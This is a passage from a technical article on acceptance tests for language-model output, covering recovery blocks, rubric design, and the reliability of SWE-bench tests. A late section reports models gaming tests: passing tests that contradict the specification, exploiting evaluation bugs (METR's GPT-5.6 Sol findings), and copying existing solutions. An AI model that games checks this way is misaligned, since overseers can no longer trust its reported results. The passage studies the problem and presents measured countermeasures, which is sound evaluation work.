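According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), most studies of this kind of sampling still assumed an accurate test. By 2026, researchers had begun to plan around the limit. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026), for example, cites it as the reason the choice of budget matters. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) varies the strength of the test by constructing artificial tests that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. If a model is right 40% of the time and the tests never reject a correct program, the single-block formula gives limits of 47%, 57% and 73% for these three tests.

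To compare the formula with real tests, Iyengar let difficulty vary between problems and estimated the rates from a small labelled sample. On competitive programming problems, the formula predicted success at up to 8,192 attempts with an average error of 2.1 percentage points, slightly better than the 2.8 points for a curve fitted directly to the early results. The same method was more useful for choosing how to spend a budget. In every setting, it came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while each fixed rule he tried, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

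Selecting from several answers has also improved results on some tasks. Iyengar reports that choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many weak checkers was correct on 86–93% of one set of mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for a method that used model judges to accept or reject answers. But on a set of difficult science questions, choosing by combined score was correct only about 43% of the time, which was worse than a single call to a judge.

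How strict a test should be depends on how many attempts the program can make. For the model that is right 40% of the time, a stricter test might have a miss rate of 5% but reject 30% of correct answers. With three attempts, the program returns a correct answer 61% of the time using the strict test and 66.5% using the original. With five, the strict test does better, at 76% compared with 74%, because there are enough attempts to make up for its false rejections. The strict test is safer in both cases. With five attempts, the program returns a wrong answer 8% of the time using the strict test, compared with 23% using the original.

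Iyengar found the same pattern in a coding agent's solutions to real software issues. With one attempt, using a model judge reduced the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct solutions and the agent could not try again. The plan that gave the most correct answers was to use no test for one attempt, a lenient test for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Ranking plans this way counts silent errors and error exits as equally bad. If silent errors are worse, a test may be worth using even for a single attempt.

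Retries make up for false rejections only if some correct answers can pass. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* describes a widely used check for arithmetic problems that looks for the words "The answer is" followed by a number. It rejects many correct answers that are worded differently. If a model never uses that wording, the check will reject every attempt, as the sum test did with the correctly sorted decimals.

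Adding more checks of the same kind does not reliably lower the miss rate. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied cases in which a selector picked a wrong program from 64 candidates even though a correct one was available. When the task description contained a false premise, raising the number of model-written tests from 5 to 30 made almost no difference on one benchmark and helped only modestly on another. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system in which one component proposes errors in a solution and another checks whether they are real. Examining solutions in finer detail caught more wrong ones at first, but the improvement then levelled off.

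A better model may also increase a test's miss rate. Iyengar found that HumanEval's ordinary tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the miss rate rose almost perfectly in step with accuracy, probably because a stronger model's wrong programs are closer to correct and fail only on unusual inputs that the tests do not include.

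This is compatible with the 2024 finding that weaker models have a larger share of wrong programs among those that pass. Iyengar presents his result as a replication, but the two papers measure different things. The miss rate is the share of wrong answers that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing answers that are wrong. Suppose one model is right 10% of the time and has a miss rate of 1.5%, while another is right 90% of the time and has a miss rate of 31%. With no false rejections, about 12% of the first model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 3% of the second's, even though the test catches a smaller share of the second model's mistakes.

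These measurements come from existing collections of answers, many from models well behind the best available by 2026. The formulas still apply to newer models, but the old miss rates may not. If a test produces a score, engineers can adjust the pass mark for a new model. When Iyengar reset the pass marks of 19 reward models so that each accepted 90% of correct answers from both a weaker and a stronger model, the stronger model's wrong answers no longer passed more often than the weaker model's. Unit tests have no pass mark to adjust, so the only remedy is to write better tests.

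## What can a test check in an open-ended answer?

The developers of recovery blocks disagreed about how much an acceptance test should establish. Randell and colleagues argued in 1978 that designers could aim only for "acceptability", a lower standard than absolute correctness. They pointed out that a specification may depend on facts outside the computer, that no check is completely independent of the system it examines, and that thorough checks slow the system down. They gave the example of a stock-control program, which cannot guard against data that is valid but incorrect. If a clerk enters 41 boxes instead of 14, the program can keep consistent records that do not match what is on the shelves.

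By 1983 Melliar-Smith, a co-author of the original 1974 paper, thought this view had encouraged designers to write tests that were too lax. He called the trend "regrettable" because he believed a system's reliability depended mainly on the quality of its acceptance tests.

Part of his reasoning concerned recovery blocks that contain other recovery blocks. Suppose each alternate contains *M* smaller blocks. Its result can be wrong because of a mistake in its own code or because one of the *M* inner tests missed an error. The outer test misses a fraction *b* of these wrong results. As results pass outwards, undetected errors level off if *b* × *M* is less than 1 and multiply if it is more than 1. With five inner blocks, a miss rate of 10% is low enough (0.1 × 5 = 0.5), but 30% is not (0.3 × 5 = 1.5).

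Rigorous tests take a lot of computing. Melliar-Smith expected a test to take about as much as the calculation it checked. Some people had suggested that it should take only 10% as much, which he thought was probably optimistic.

Some tests seem to take far more computation than that. For example, adding an item to a heap, a data structure that keeps its items partly in order, takes about 20 steps when the heap holds a million items, but checking that the whole heap is still in order takes about a million. Melliar-Smith proposed checking only the operation. If the heap was in order before and the operation did exactly what its specification required, the heap must still be in order. The test then has to confirm that the operation changed the right items correctly and changed nothing else. This is possible because the values saved for restoring the state record every change, but the recovery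 mechanisms of the time did not offer such a check.

The same approach suits a language model that edits documents. If a user asks it to correct one date in a 50-page report, a program can compare the old and new versions and reject any other change. If the original was acceptable, nobody has to check the 50 pages again. When the model writes the report from scratch, the program has no earlier version to compare it with.

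### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Some answers take much less work to check than to find. Someone factoring 8,633 by dividing it by each prime number in turn would try 23 primes before reaching 89, which divides it evenly. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. The test also has to require both factors to be greater than 1, or it would accept 1 × 8,633. With that condition, it accepts every correct pair of factors and no others.

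Randell and colleagues called this a reversal check because it works back from the result to the input. They noted that it is much less convenient for a program that reports only whether a number is prime, since a yes or no answer gives the test nothing to multiply.

Blum and Kannan (1995) studied this kind of checking more generally in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*. A program checker decides whether a program's answer to one particular input is correct. This is easier than proving the whole program correct, because the checker doesn't have to establish that the program works on any other input. UC Davis' *Lecture 10*, a set of course notes, credits the idea to Manuel Blum and presents it as a response to buggy code, alongside testing and formal verification.

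Blum and Kannan also required the checker's own work to take less time, on large inputs, than any correct program for the same job. The checker therefore can't solve the problem again and has to use a different method. The programmer in the 1990 experiment who rewrote a whole program as his check would have broken this rule.

A research grant abstract in the Grantome database gives an example using graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Finding the right relabelling can be hard, but if a program supplies one, a checker can confirm that the lines match.

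If the program answers that the graphs are not isomorphic, it has no relabelling to supply. The checker can still test the answer by choosing one of the two graphs at random, shuffling its labels and asking the program whether the result is isomorphic to the first graph. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a correct program will answer yes whenever the checker chose the first graph and no whenever it chose the second. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one the checker chose, so the program's answer matches the choice only half the time. A wrong answer therefore has about a one in a million chance (0.5²⁰) of passing 20 rounds.

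Another abstract on Grantome describes this general approach, in which a checker runs the program on several inputs related to the original one. The check that swapped the two inputs of the "3n+1" programs also did this, but without a guarantee.

The graph example also shows that a result can be easier to check if the program supplies more than the bare answer. Asking a language model for citations is similar, but a citation only gives the reader a place to look, whereas a relabelling proves that two graphs match.

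### Why a report is harder to check

A test can work even when many answers are acceptable, as long as a precise rule separates them from all the others. For example, the same test accepts both 6 × 10 and 4 × 15 as factorizations of 60. A compiler can translate a program into machine code in many ways, and a checker can confirm that one translation is correct without working out whether it is the fastest.

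Nobody has such a rule for a good report. The specification is usually a short request, and much of the report's usefulness depends on what its reader already knows and has to decide. Melliar-Smith's definition of a system excluded anything that determines its own goals, so someone had to specify the service, though not necessarily in advance. A person who asks for a report may not be able to specify what they wanted until they see one that lacks it.

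Melliar-Smith considered writing acceptance tests from users' statements of what they need. Users can recognise these statements as right more easily than a long technical specification, but he warned that it is hard to make sure they are complete. Many of them also apply to the whole system, so when a test fails, the system has to return to a much earlier state. Similarly, a requirement for a report such as "a busy owner can act on it" cannot be tested until the model has written the whole document.

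Omissions are particularly hard to detect. If a sorting routine loses a number, a test can detect the loss by comparing the output with the input. But a report on a long document is supposed to leave most of it out. To find a harmful omission, someone has to decide which parts the reader needs, which is a large part of writing the report. A test that does this properly may well take as much work as the original task, as Melliar-Smith predicted for ordinary programs.

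### An acceptance test for a briefing

Suppose a city adopts a 40-page regulation on rental scooters. The owner of a firm that already rents out 30 scooters wants a two-page briefing on it, with citations, and asks a language model to write one. The regulation is invented for this example, and these are the provisions that matter to the owner:

- Article 1: the regulation takes effect on 1 March 2027.
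- Article 4: a firm needs a permit to rent out scooters.
- Article 6: firms already trading may continue without a permit until the city decides on their application, provided that they apply within 90 days of the regulation taking effect.
- Article 9: firms must report injuries to the city within 72 hours.
- Article 12: the fine for trading illegally without a permit is €200 per scooter.
- Article 15: firms with fewer than 50 scooters do not have to report injuries.

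An acceptance test for the briefing might contain six checks:

1. Form: it has no more than 1,000 words, includes sections on duties, dates and penalties, and cites an article for every duty.
2. Internal consistency: dates and amounts do not change from one section to another.
3. Agreement with the source: the cited articles exist, quotations match them word for word, and each date or amount appears in the article cited for it.
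4. Simulation: a reader who has seen only the briefing can say whether the firm may trade on 2 March 2027 (yes), whether it must report injuries (no) and what the fine would be for 30 scooters (€6,000).
5. Rubric: the briefing meets a written list of criteria, which require it to explain who needs a permit, the position of firms already trading and any exemption that applies to the owner.
6. Overall judgement: a reviewer considers it good enough to send.

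The checks are ordered roughly by how much they try to establish, starting with the least. A form check catches a missing section, a file that does not open or an answer that stops mid-sentence. Code can do this almost perfectly and with little compute. But a briefing about a different city's scooter regulation, or one that gets every duty wrong, could also pass.

A consistency check catches a briefing that gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours in one place and 48 in another. At least one figure must be wrong, although the check does not show which. If the briefing gives 48 hours both times, it passes even if that is wrong. A model that misreads the article at the start may well repeat the mistake, so consistency is only weak evidence of accuracy.

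Comparing the briefing with the regulation catches the repeated 48 hours, along with invented articles and altered quotations, but it cannot detect an error in the source. If the city has amended Article 9 and the system has an old copy, an outdated deadline will pass the test, much as the wrong number of boxes did in the stock-control program. Randell and colleagues recommended checking results immediately before they leave the system, to minimise the time between check and use. This would help only if the test also fetched the current regulation.

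A quotation can also be accurate but misleading. The briefing could correctly quote Article 9's duty to report injuries without mentioning that Article 15 exempts the owner's firm. Paraphrases are even harder to check, because code can compare the words in two sentences but cannot easily establish that differently worded sentences mean the same thing.

Simulation can catch the missing exemption. A reader who has seen only Article 9 will answer that the firm must report injuries, and the test will reject the briefing. For other outputs, the equivalent might be running a spreadsheet's formulas or trying out a travel plan against a timetable. These tests examine what happens when someone uses the result, but only in the cases their designer chose, which is also the main limitation of test suites for code. If the simulated reader is a language model, it may fill a gap in the briefing from its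 general knowledge, and the test may then pass a text that would mislead the owner.

A rubric can check qualities that can't be calculated, such as whether the briefing explains a rule clearly or includes what its reader needs. It is the most direct way to look for omissions because it lists what should be present, but it can't catch an omission if its writer left that item off the list. A broad item such as "Explains the position of firms already trading" works for many regulations, but a single vague sentence might satisfy it. "States that firms already trading must apply within 90 days" is much stricter, but it can't be reused for the next regulation, and its writer must already have found the 90-day rule.

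Overall judgement is the only one of the six that can catch a problem nobody anticipated. A reviewer might notice that a briefing is insulting, or that it buries the one urgent point on the second page. But engineers reviewing the log of rejections can learn little from a single verdict. A reviewer also cannot tell what is missing without reading all 40 pages of the regulation, which takes almost as much work as writing the briefing.

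Narrow checks are still needed alongside the broader ones. An experienced reviewer who judges a briefing excellent can easily overlook a wrong digit in an article number, which a few lines of code would catch every time.

### Passing the wrong briefing

Suppose the model writes a clear, well-organised briefing that says: "Firms already trading may continue without a permit until the city decides on their application (Article 6)." The briefing leaves out the requirement to apply within 90 days. The owner concludes that there is no hurry, applies in July and faces a fine of €6,000.

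The briefing passes every check. It has the right sections and citations, and its dates and amounts are consistent. The sentence from Article 6 matches the regulation word for word because the quotation stops just before the condition. The simulated reader answers all three questions correctly, but none is about when to apply. The briefing explains the position of firms already trading, as the rubric requires. A reviewer who has not studied Article 6 sees nothing wrong with it.

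Another briefing tells the owner, "Apply for a permit by 30 May 2027 (Article 6)." The deadline is correct, because 30 May is 90 days after 1 March, and it is more useful than the regulation's own wording. But the date does not appear in Article 6, so the briefing fails a test that compares it with the source.

The source check was meant to prevent invented dates, but here it rejects a briefing that calculates the deadline for the reader. If the model writes that better briefing first, the recovery block will discard it and try again, and might then accept one that gives no deadline.

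An engineer could fix the false rejection by letting the test calculate dates. The test would then need a rule for whether the 90 days include 1 March, because including it would make the deadline 29 May. A mistake in that rule would produce new false rejections and could let wrong dates through.

The omission is harder to fix in general. A question about the application deadline would catch it, but someone has to notice the deadline before they can add the question. The model could also be required to list every article, with either the place where the briefing covers it or a reason for omitting it. This would give a reviewer something to inspect, as the relabelling did for the graphs. The list would have to include individual conditions, because the faulty briefing does cover Article 6 and a list of whole articles would not reveal the omission.

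### How people write criteria

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied how well people could write tests for model outputs with help from a model. They built a tool called EvalGen, in which GPT-4 suggests criteria and writes several checks for each one, either as code or as instructions for a model judge. The user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad and can also change the criteria. EvalGen then selects the checks that best match the user's marks.

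They tried it on two tasks using GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was already weak compared with the best models of its time. One was to extract information from transcripts of doctor-patient calls without revealing personal details, and the other was to write descriptions of Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded all the outputs so the team could measure both kinds of mistake in the finished tests. The last row of this table follows from the other figures.

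| | Medical calls | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 84 | 100 |
| Good outputs before testing | 68% | 51% |
| Checks in the test | 3 | 4 |
| Miss rate (*b*) | 67% | 27% |
| False rejection rate (*a*) | 10% | 39% |
| Good outputs among those that passed | 74% | 70% |

The medical test missed two-thirds of the bad outputs, so it only slightly improved the share of good ones. It required outputs to stay within a word limit, include six fields and contain no personal information. Personal information was one of the common problems in the outputs, so the weakness was probably in the check itself, which used a model, rather than in the criteria. The product test caught many more bad outputs, but it also rejected nearly four in ten of the good ones.

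SPADE, a fully automatic system, did worse than EvalGen on the product descriptions. With no person to edit its criteria, it produced nine checks. It had the same false rejection rate but missed 51% of the bad outputs. One check searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed". A description could criticise a product in many other ways, which is why EvalGen used a model for this criterion. On the medical task, the two systems had identical error rates, although SPADE used five checks and EvalGen used three. The comparison covers only two tasks, and the research team both chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs, which may have favoured EvalGen.

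Shankar and colleagues then watched nine people who had built products with language models use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. Nearly all worked on a task that seems simple, identifying up to three well-known people or other entities in each of 100 tweets and describing each in a sentence. Eight of the nine were pleased with the criteria that GPT-4 suggested. But they rated the finished checks' agreement with their own grades at only 3.8 out of 7 on average.

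One reason was that the participants changed their minds as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". Five of them wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, began by rejecting any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they decided that most of the items being proper nouns was enough. One of the two also mentioned twice that they had marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. EvalGen would have used those marks as evidence of what the participant wanted.

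People also meant different things by the same words. All the participants had a criterion that ruled out hashtags. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant did not want Nike in the answer at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which searched the answer for the "#" character. This worked for the second participant but not the first. Grading more outputs would not have helped, because every candidate check was based on the same misunderstanding. A better model might ask what the user means, but it could not tell from the criterion alone which reading was right.

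Participants could run their finished tests on all 100 outputs and look through the results. Only one went through every output to see whether the checks had caught the bad ones. The others mostly looked at rejected outputs to see whether the rejections were fair. This saves time and finds false rejections, but it doesn't find misses, the bad outputs that the checks accepted. A team could at least roughly estimate the miss rate by reading a random sample of accepted outputs.

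Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle even if people had more time, because people adapt them to the outputs they see. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme after reading students' answers. The study had only nine participants, and its 40-minute sessions cannot show whether criteria would settle over several weeks. Still, the result fits the 1990 experiment, in which most of the effective checks came from people who could see the program. It also suggests that a new prompt or model may require new criteria, since either can produce unfamiliar kinds of error.

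A recovery block can handle this if the criteria stay fixed while it runs and people revise them between runs. After each revision, the team has to recheck earlier outputs. If the scooter owner's advisers add a criterion about application deadlines, they should apply it to both new briefings and those the old test accepted.

One participant also wanted to tolerate occasional failures, but only on the less important criteria. EvalGen set a single limit on false rejections for the whole test. For the scooter briefing, a separate limit for each criterion would let the owner's advisers accept some false alarms from the check for missing deadlines, where a miss could cost €6,000, while being less strict about a briefing that is 20 words too long.

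## How reliable are executable tests of model-written code?

Code is the kind of model output best suited to acceptance tests, because a computer can run it. A test suite calls the program with chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. This takes few resources, usually gives the same verdict each time, and does not rely on the model to assess its own work. Restoring the earlier state is also easy, since programmers already keep old versions of their files. Running the code matters because a model can submit work that does not solve the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports trials of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in all of its trials, but an external check found that it had resolved the task in only 44% of them.

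A test suite can also give the same wrong verdict every time. It covers only the inputs its writer chose, and its expected results may be wrong or too specific. Much of the evidence on how often this happens comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, because several groups have rechecked its verdicts.

### How SWE-bench decides that an issue is solved

SWE-bench contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a developer resolved with a patch (a set of code changes). The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own patch.

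The benchmark applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, so a failure there means the patch has broken something else. The model sees neither set, and the issue counts as solved only if every test passes.

In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench meant to be fairer. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems for vague descriptions and tests that might reject correct work. OpenAI kept 500 of the problems.

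The verdict also depends on the software that reads the test results. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that SWE-bench's log reader often misread test names, for example when an entry ran over two lines. Their corrected reader changed the list of required tests for 271 of the 500 Verified problems and exposed 79 wrong patches that the benchmark had recorded as passes.

### Correct code that fails

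Developers write tests to check their own patch, so a different patch that also resolves the issue may fail them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 Verified problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems:

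- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not ask for.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One problem, from the Python code checker pylint, has tests that import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. A patch that does the same job with a differently named function fails before the tests check its behavior. In another problem, from the mathematics library sympy, the developer's patch fixed three issues, but the description covers only one. A model that correctly fixes that one still fails the tests for the other two.

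The 59.4% covers only problems that OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them. Unfair tests are one cause of such failures, so the figure is not the rate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 problems, which is about 16% of the 500 even if the other 362 have no such faults. Epoch AI, a research institute, had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% of the problems were flawed. The 59.4% is also not the false rejection rate, since a test that is too specific may still pass some correct patches.

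When a test checks for details missing from the problem description, a model that has seen the answer is also more likely to pass. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems, so a pass on one of those problems is weak evidence of how the model would do on a new one.

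OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate group of engineers, with five assigned to each task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

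The 30% includes both kinds of error. Strict tests and missing requirements cause false rejections, while tests that cover too little of the requested feature can let incomplete work pass. The engineers named low coverage as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified could reveal little about false acceptances because it examined only problems that o3 often failed.

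### Wrong code that passes

Someone filed an issue asking for a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a plotting library, to handle missing data in its two inputs. The developer's test covered only the case where both inputs had missing values. One agent's patch passed the test, although it stopped with an error when only one input had missing values.

Yu and colleagues found this patch by having GPT-4o write additional tests and comparing how the agent's patch and the developer's patch behaved on them. Two of the researchers then reviewed each difference by hand. They identified 36 problems whose tests were inadequate in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-problem subset that overlaps with Verified. On the 26 such problems in Verified, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed were wrong (15.7%). On the 23 in Lite, 170 of 599 were wrong (28.4%). OpenAI's engineers had already vetted the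 Verified problems, so even experienced people may not notice that a test leaves out an important case.

These percentages apply only to problems with inadequate tests, and the effect on overall scores was much smaller. After Yu and colleagues added the new tests and corrected the log reader, the leading agent's score on Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, because 7 of its 275 accepted patches were wrong. Their method could examine only problems that at least one agent had apparently solved, and it found only the errors that GPT-4o's tests triggered.

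Other checks have found more. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes PatchDiff, a study of 877 patches that had passed. When the researchers ran a wider set of the developers' own tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) gives the same rate as an average across three systems and attributes it to a flaw in how SWE-bench validates patches. It also cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from an older agent, in which 12.75% were wrong but had passed.

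PatchDiff also generated new inputs and found that 260 of the 877 patches (30%) behaved differently from the developer's patch. A difference is not necessarily an error, since the issue may not specify every behaviour. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches and found that 22 were definitely wrong, 4 were correct and 51 were uncertain. If those 77 were typical, about 8% to 28% of all accepted patches were wrong, depending on how many of the uncertain ones were wrong.

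This helps to explain the higher figure in *SWE-Proof* (2026), which reports that new tests overturned 26.8% of the patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified. A new test counted if the developer's patch passed it and the agent's patch failed it, so some overturned patches may have been legitimate alternatives. But the paper calculates the 26.8% by subtracting one pass rate from another, so the share of accepted patches that were overturned could be higher.

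These figures are shares of the accepted patches, so none of them is a miss rate. We can roughly estimate a miss rate for the agent that scored 55%, which failed 225 problems. If all of those patches were wrong, and 7 of the accepted patches were too, the tests missed 3% of its errors (7/232). If instead 26.8% of its accepted patches were wrong, the miss rate would be about 25%. The estimate depends heavily on how hard someone looks for errors and on whether they count every departure from the developer's patch as an error.

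### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Besides working code, a patch to a software project usually needs documentation, its own tests and a style that other people can maintain. The people in charge of the project, its maintainers, check for these before they merge the patch into the official version.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave 18 issues from two large open-source projects to an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's work passed the developers' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, and none was ready to merge. Only 4 of those 15 had passed the tests, so the review provides little evidence about patches that pass. All 4 lacked adequate tests of their own, 3 had poor documentation, 3 had formatting problems and 1 did not implement the core function correctly.

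In a larger study from March 2026, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by five models, covering 95 issues. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. To see how strict or inconsistent their reviews were, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these.

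METR scored the models relative to that 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Scores based on their decisions averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark's own. The most recent models in the study dated from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Unlike human developers, the agents also couldn't revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the problems.

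Whether an unmergeable patch counts as a miss depends on what the acceptance test is for. The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't resolve the issue or broke other code, which are errors by any standard, and others for code quality. Clumsy code may be acceptable if a team only needs a quick fix for its own use, but if its pipeline merges whatever passes, the test has to catch clumsy code too. SWE-bench's tests are much weaker for automatic merging than for quick fixes.

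METR also looked for false rejections. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a correct patch for only one issue. This result isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 59.4% because the two groups measured different things. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, whereas METR's maintainers checked whether particular rejected patches were correct. A patch can be wrong even when the test is unfair. OpenAI also chose problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed, which makes unfair tests more likely. With only 27 issues, METR's result is statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%.

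### When the producer aims at the test

A model's ordinary mistakes are unrelated to the test, so the test catches some of them by chance. If the model can see the test, or was rewarded in training for passing similar ones, passing becomes a goal in itself, and a miss rate that engineers measured on ordinary errors no longer applies.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and the test misses 5% of the model's ordinary errors and never rejects correct code. About 1% of the accepted results are then wrong. Now suppose that in half of the cases it can't solve, the model writes code just to pass the test, and that this code passes four times out of five. The miss rate rises to 42.5% (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8), and almost 10% of the accepted results are wrong, even though the test is the same and the model solves as many tasks as before.

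Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models pass tests by violating the specification. They altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written specification and told the models to follow the specification. A correct program therefore fails, so every pass is a violation. In one version they changed a single expected value, and in another they added a test that contradicted an existing one. The models could read the tests and submit up to ten times.

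On the SWE-bench problems, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with a changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Every accepted patch is wrong, so the tests in the first group accepted at least 76% of GPT-5's wrong patches. On short competitive programming problems with a changed value, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%. Newer Claude models passed fewer of the altered SWE-bench tasks than an older one, so more capable models do not necessarily pass such tasks more often.

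These tasks are an extreme case because honest work can never pass. The OpenAI audits found milder conflicts in ordinary test suites. If a visible test rejects work that meets the specification, a model can pass only by following the test instead of the specification. False rejections can therefore lead to misses when the producer sees the tests.

The effect can be large enough to make a measurement meaningless. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows. The estimate depended on how METR counted those runs:

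| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. Discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting cheating as failure ignores the possibility that the model might have done the task honestly, and it works only for the cheating that METR detected. Ordinary acceptance tests are worse, because they record a pass and nobody checks how the model obtained it.

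Hiding the tests does not remove the influence of training. Developers often train models with automatic rewards for passing checks, and METR suggested in 2025 that this may make models better at work a program can score than at the rest of the job, such as documentation and code quality. METR's comparison of 18 issues could not test this hypothesis.

A model may also find the answer without solving the problem. In METR's 2025 study, the agent found the developer's solution online several times, and METR excluded those runs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied existing solutions. The copied code may be correct, so better tests of its behaviour would not detect this. A pass obtained by copying is not evidence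 of what the model can do on a problem that nobody has solved.

### Practices with a measured benefit

Zhong and colleagues also changed the working conditions and measured how often the models passed the impossible tasks.

| Change | Passes on impossible tasks | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Fell to near zero | Fewer solved |
| Give stricter instructions (GPT-5, short programming problems) | Fell from 92% to 1% | No significant change |
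| Let the model stop and ask for a person (GPT-5, SWE-bench) | Fell from 54% to 9% | Small loss |
| Allow repeated submissions with feedback (average of all models, SWE-bench) | Rose from 33% to 38% | Solved rose from 80% to 83% |

Hiding the tests had the most consistent effect, but models also use tests legitimately to debug their code. Letting them read but not change the tests preserved ordinary performance and prevented some violations. Stricter instructions were much less effective on SWE-bench than on short problems; on SWE-bench, they lowered GPT-5's violation rate only from 66% to 54%. The option to ask for human help gives the model its own error exit. It worked well for GPT-5 and o3 but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1, so a team would have to try it on the model it uses.

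Retries weaken the protection that hidden tests give, because each reported rejection gives the model information about the test, and more if the report includes the error message. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish tests that influence the choice of a patch from evidence held back until the choice is final. A pipeline could give the model one set of tests to work with, then run a separate set once before accepting the final patch. If that patch fails, the block should take the error exit, because sending the result back for another attempt would let the model fit its code to the separate set too.

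Adding tests catches wrong patches that the original suite accepted, and it can be cheap. Yu and colleagues spent an average of $1.60 per problem on model calls to generate new tests, although running everything took 300 hours on cloud servers. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two weaknesses in existing suites. Some never run part of the code that the patch changed, so the system writes tests to reach it. Others run the code but do not check its behaviour closely enough, so the system creates plausible wrong patches that pass the existing tests and then writes tests to reject them.

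Adding tests can also increase false rejections, particularly if the test writer takes every expected result from the developer's patch. In one study that Wu and colleagues cite, 45 of 177 correct patches had different code from the developer's version, and some changed a different part of the program. New tests should accept alternatives like these. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) provides a way to check this by running a test suite on correct and incorrect patches for the same issue, which gives estimates of the false rejection rate and the miss rate. A team could do the same with patches from its own project, as long as they include errors made by the model the team currently uses.

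*SWE-Proof* replaces the finite list of examples with a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the code must do, which a computer can use to check a proof. Such a proof can cover inputs that no test covers, but it still relies on the specification being right, as recovery blocks always have. When agents wrote formal specifications themselves, the extra tests lowered their average pass rate by only 0.1 points, compared with 27.0 points when they wrote specifications in structured English.

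Human review of patches that pass the tests catches problems the tests weren't designed to detect. In METR's larger study, reviewers found both functional errors and poor code. But review takes a lot of work, and maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged, which suggests a high false rejection rate. A person can often repair a rejected patch, so the block doesn't have to start over. In the 2025 study, METR roughly estimated that the four patches that had passed would take 26 minutes each to fix, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that the original developers needed to write theirs.

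## Can a language model serve as the acceptance test?

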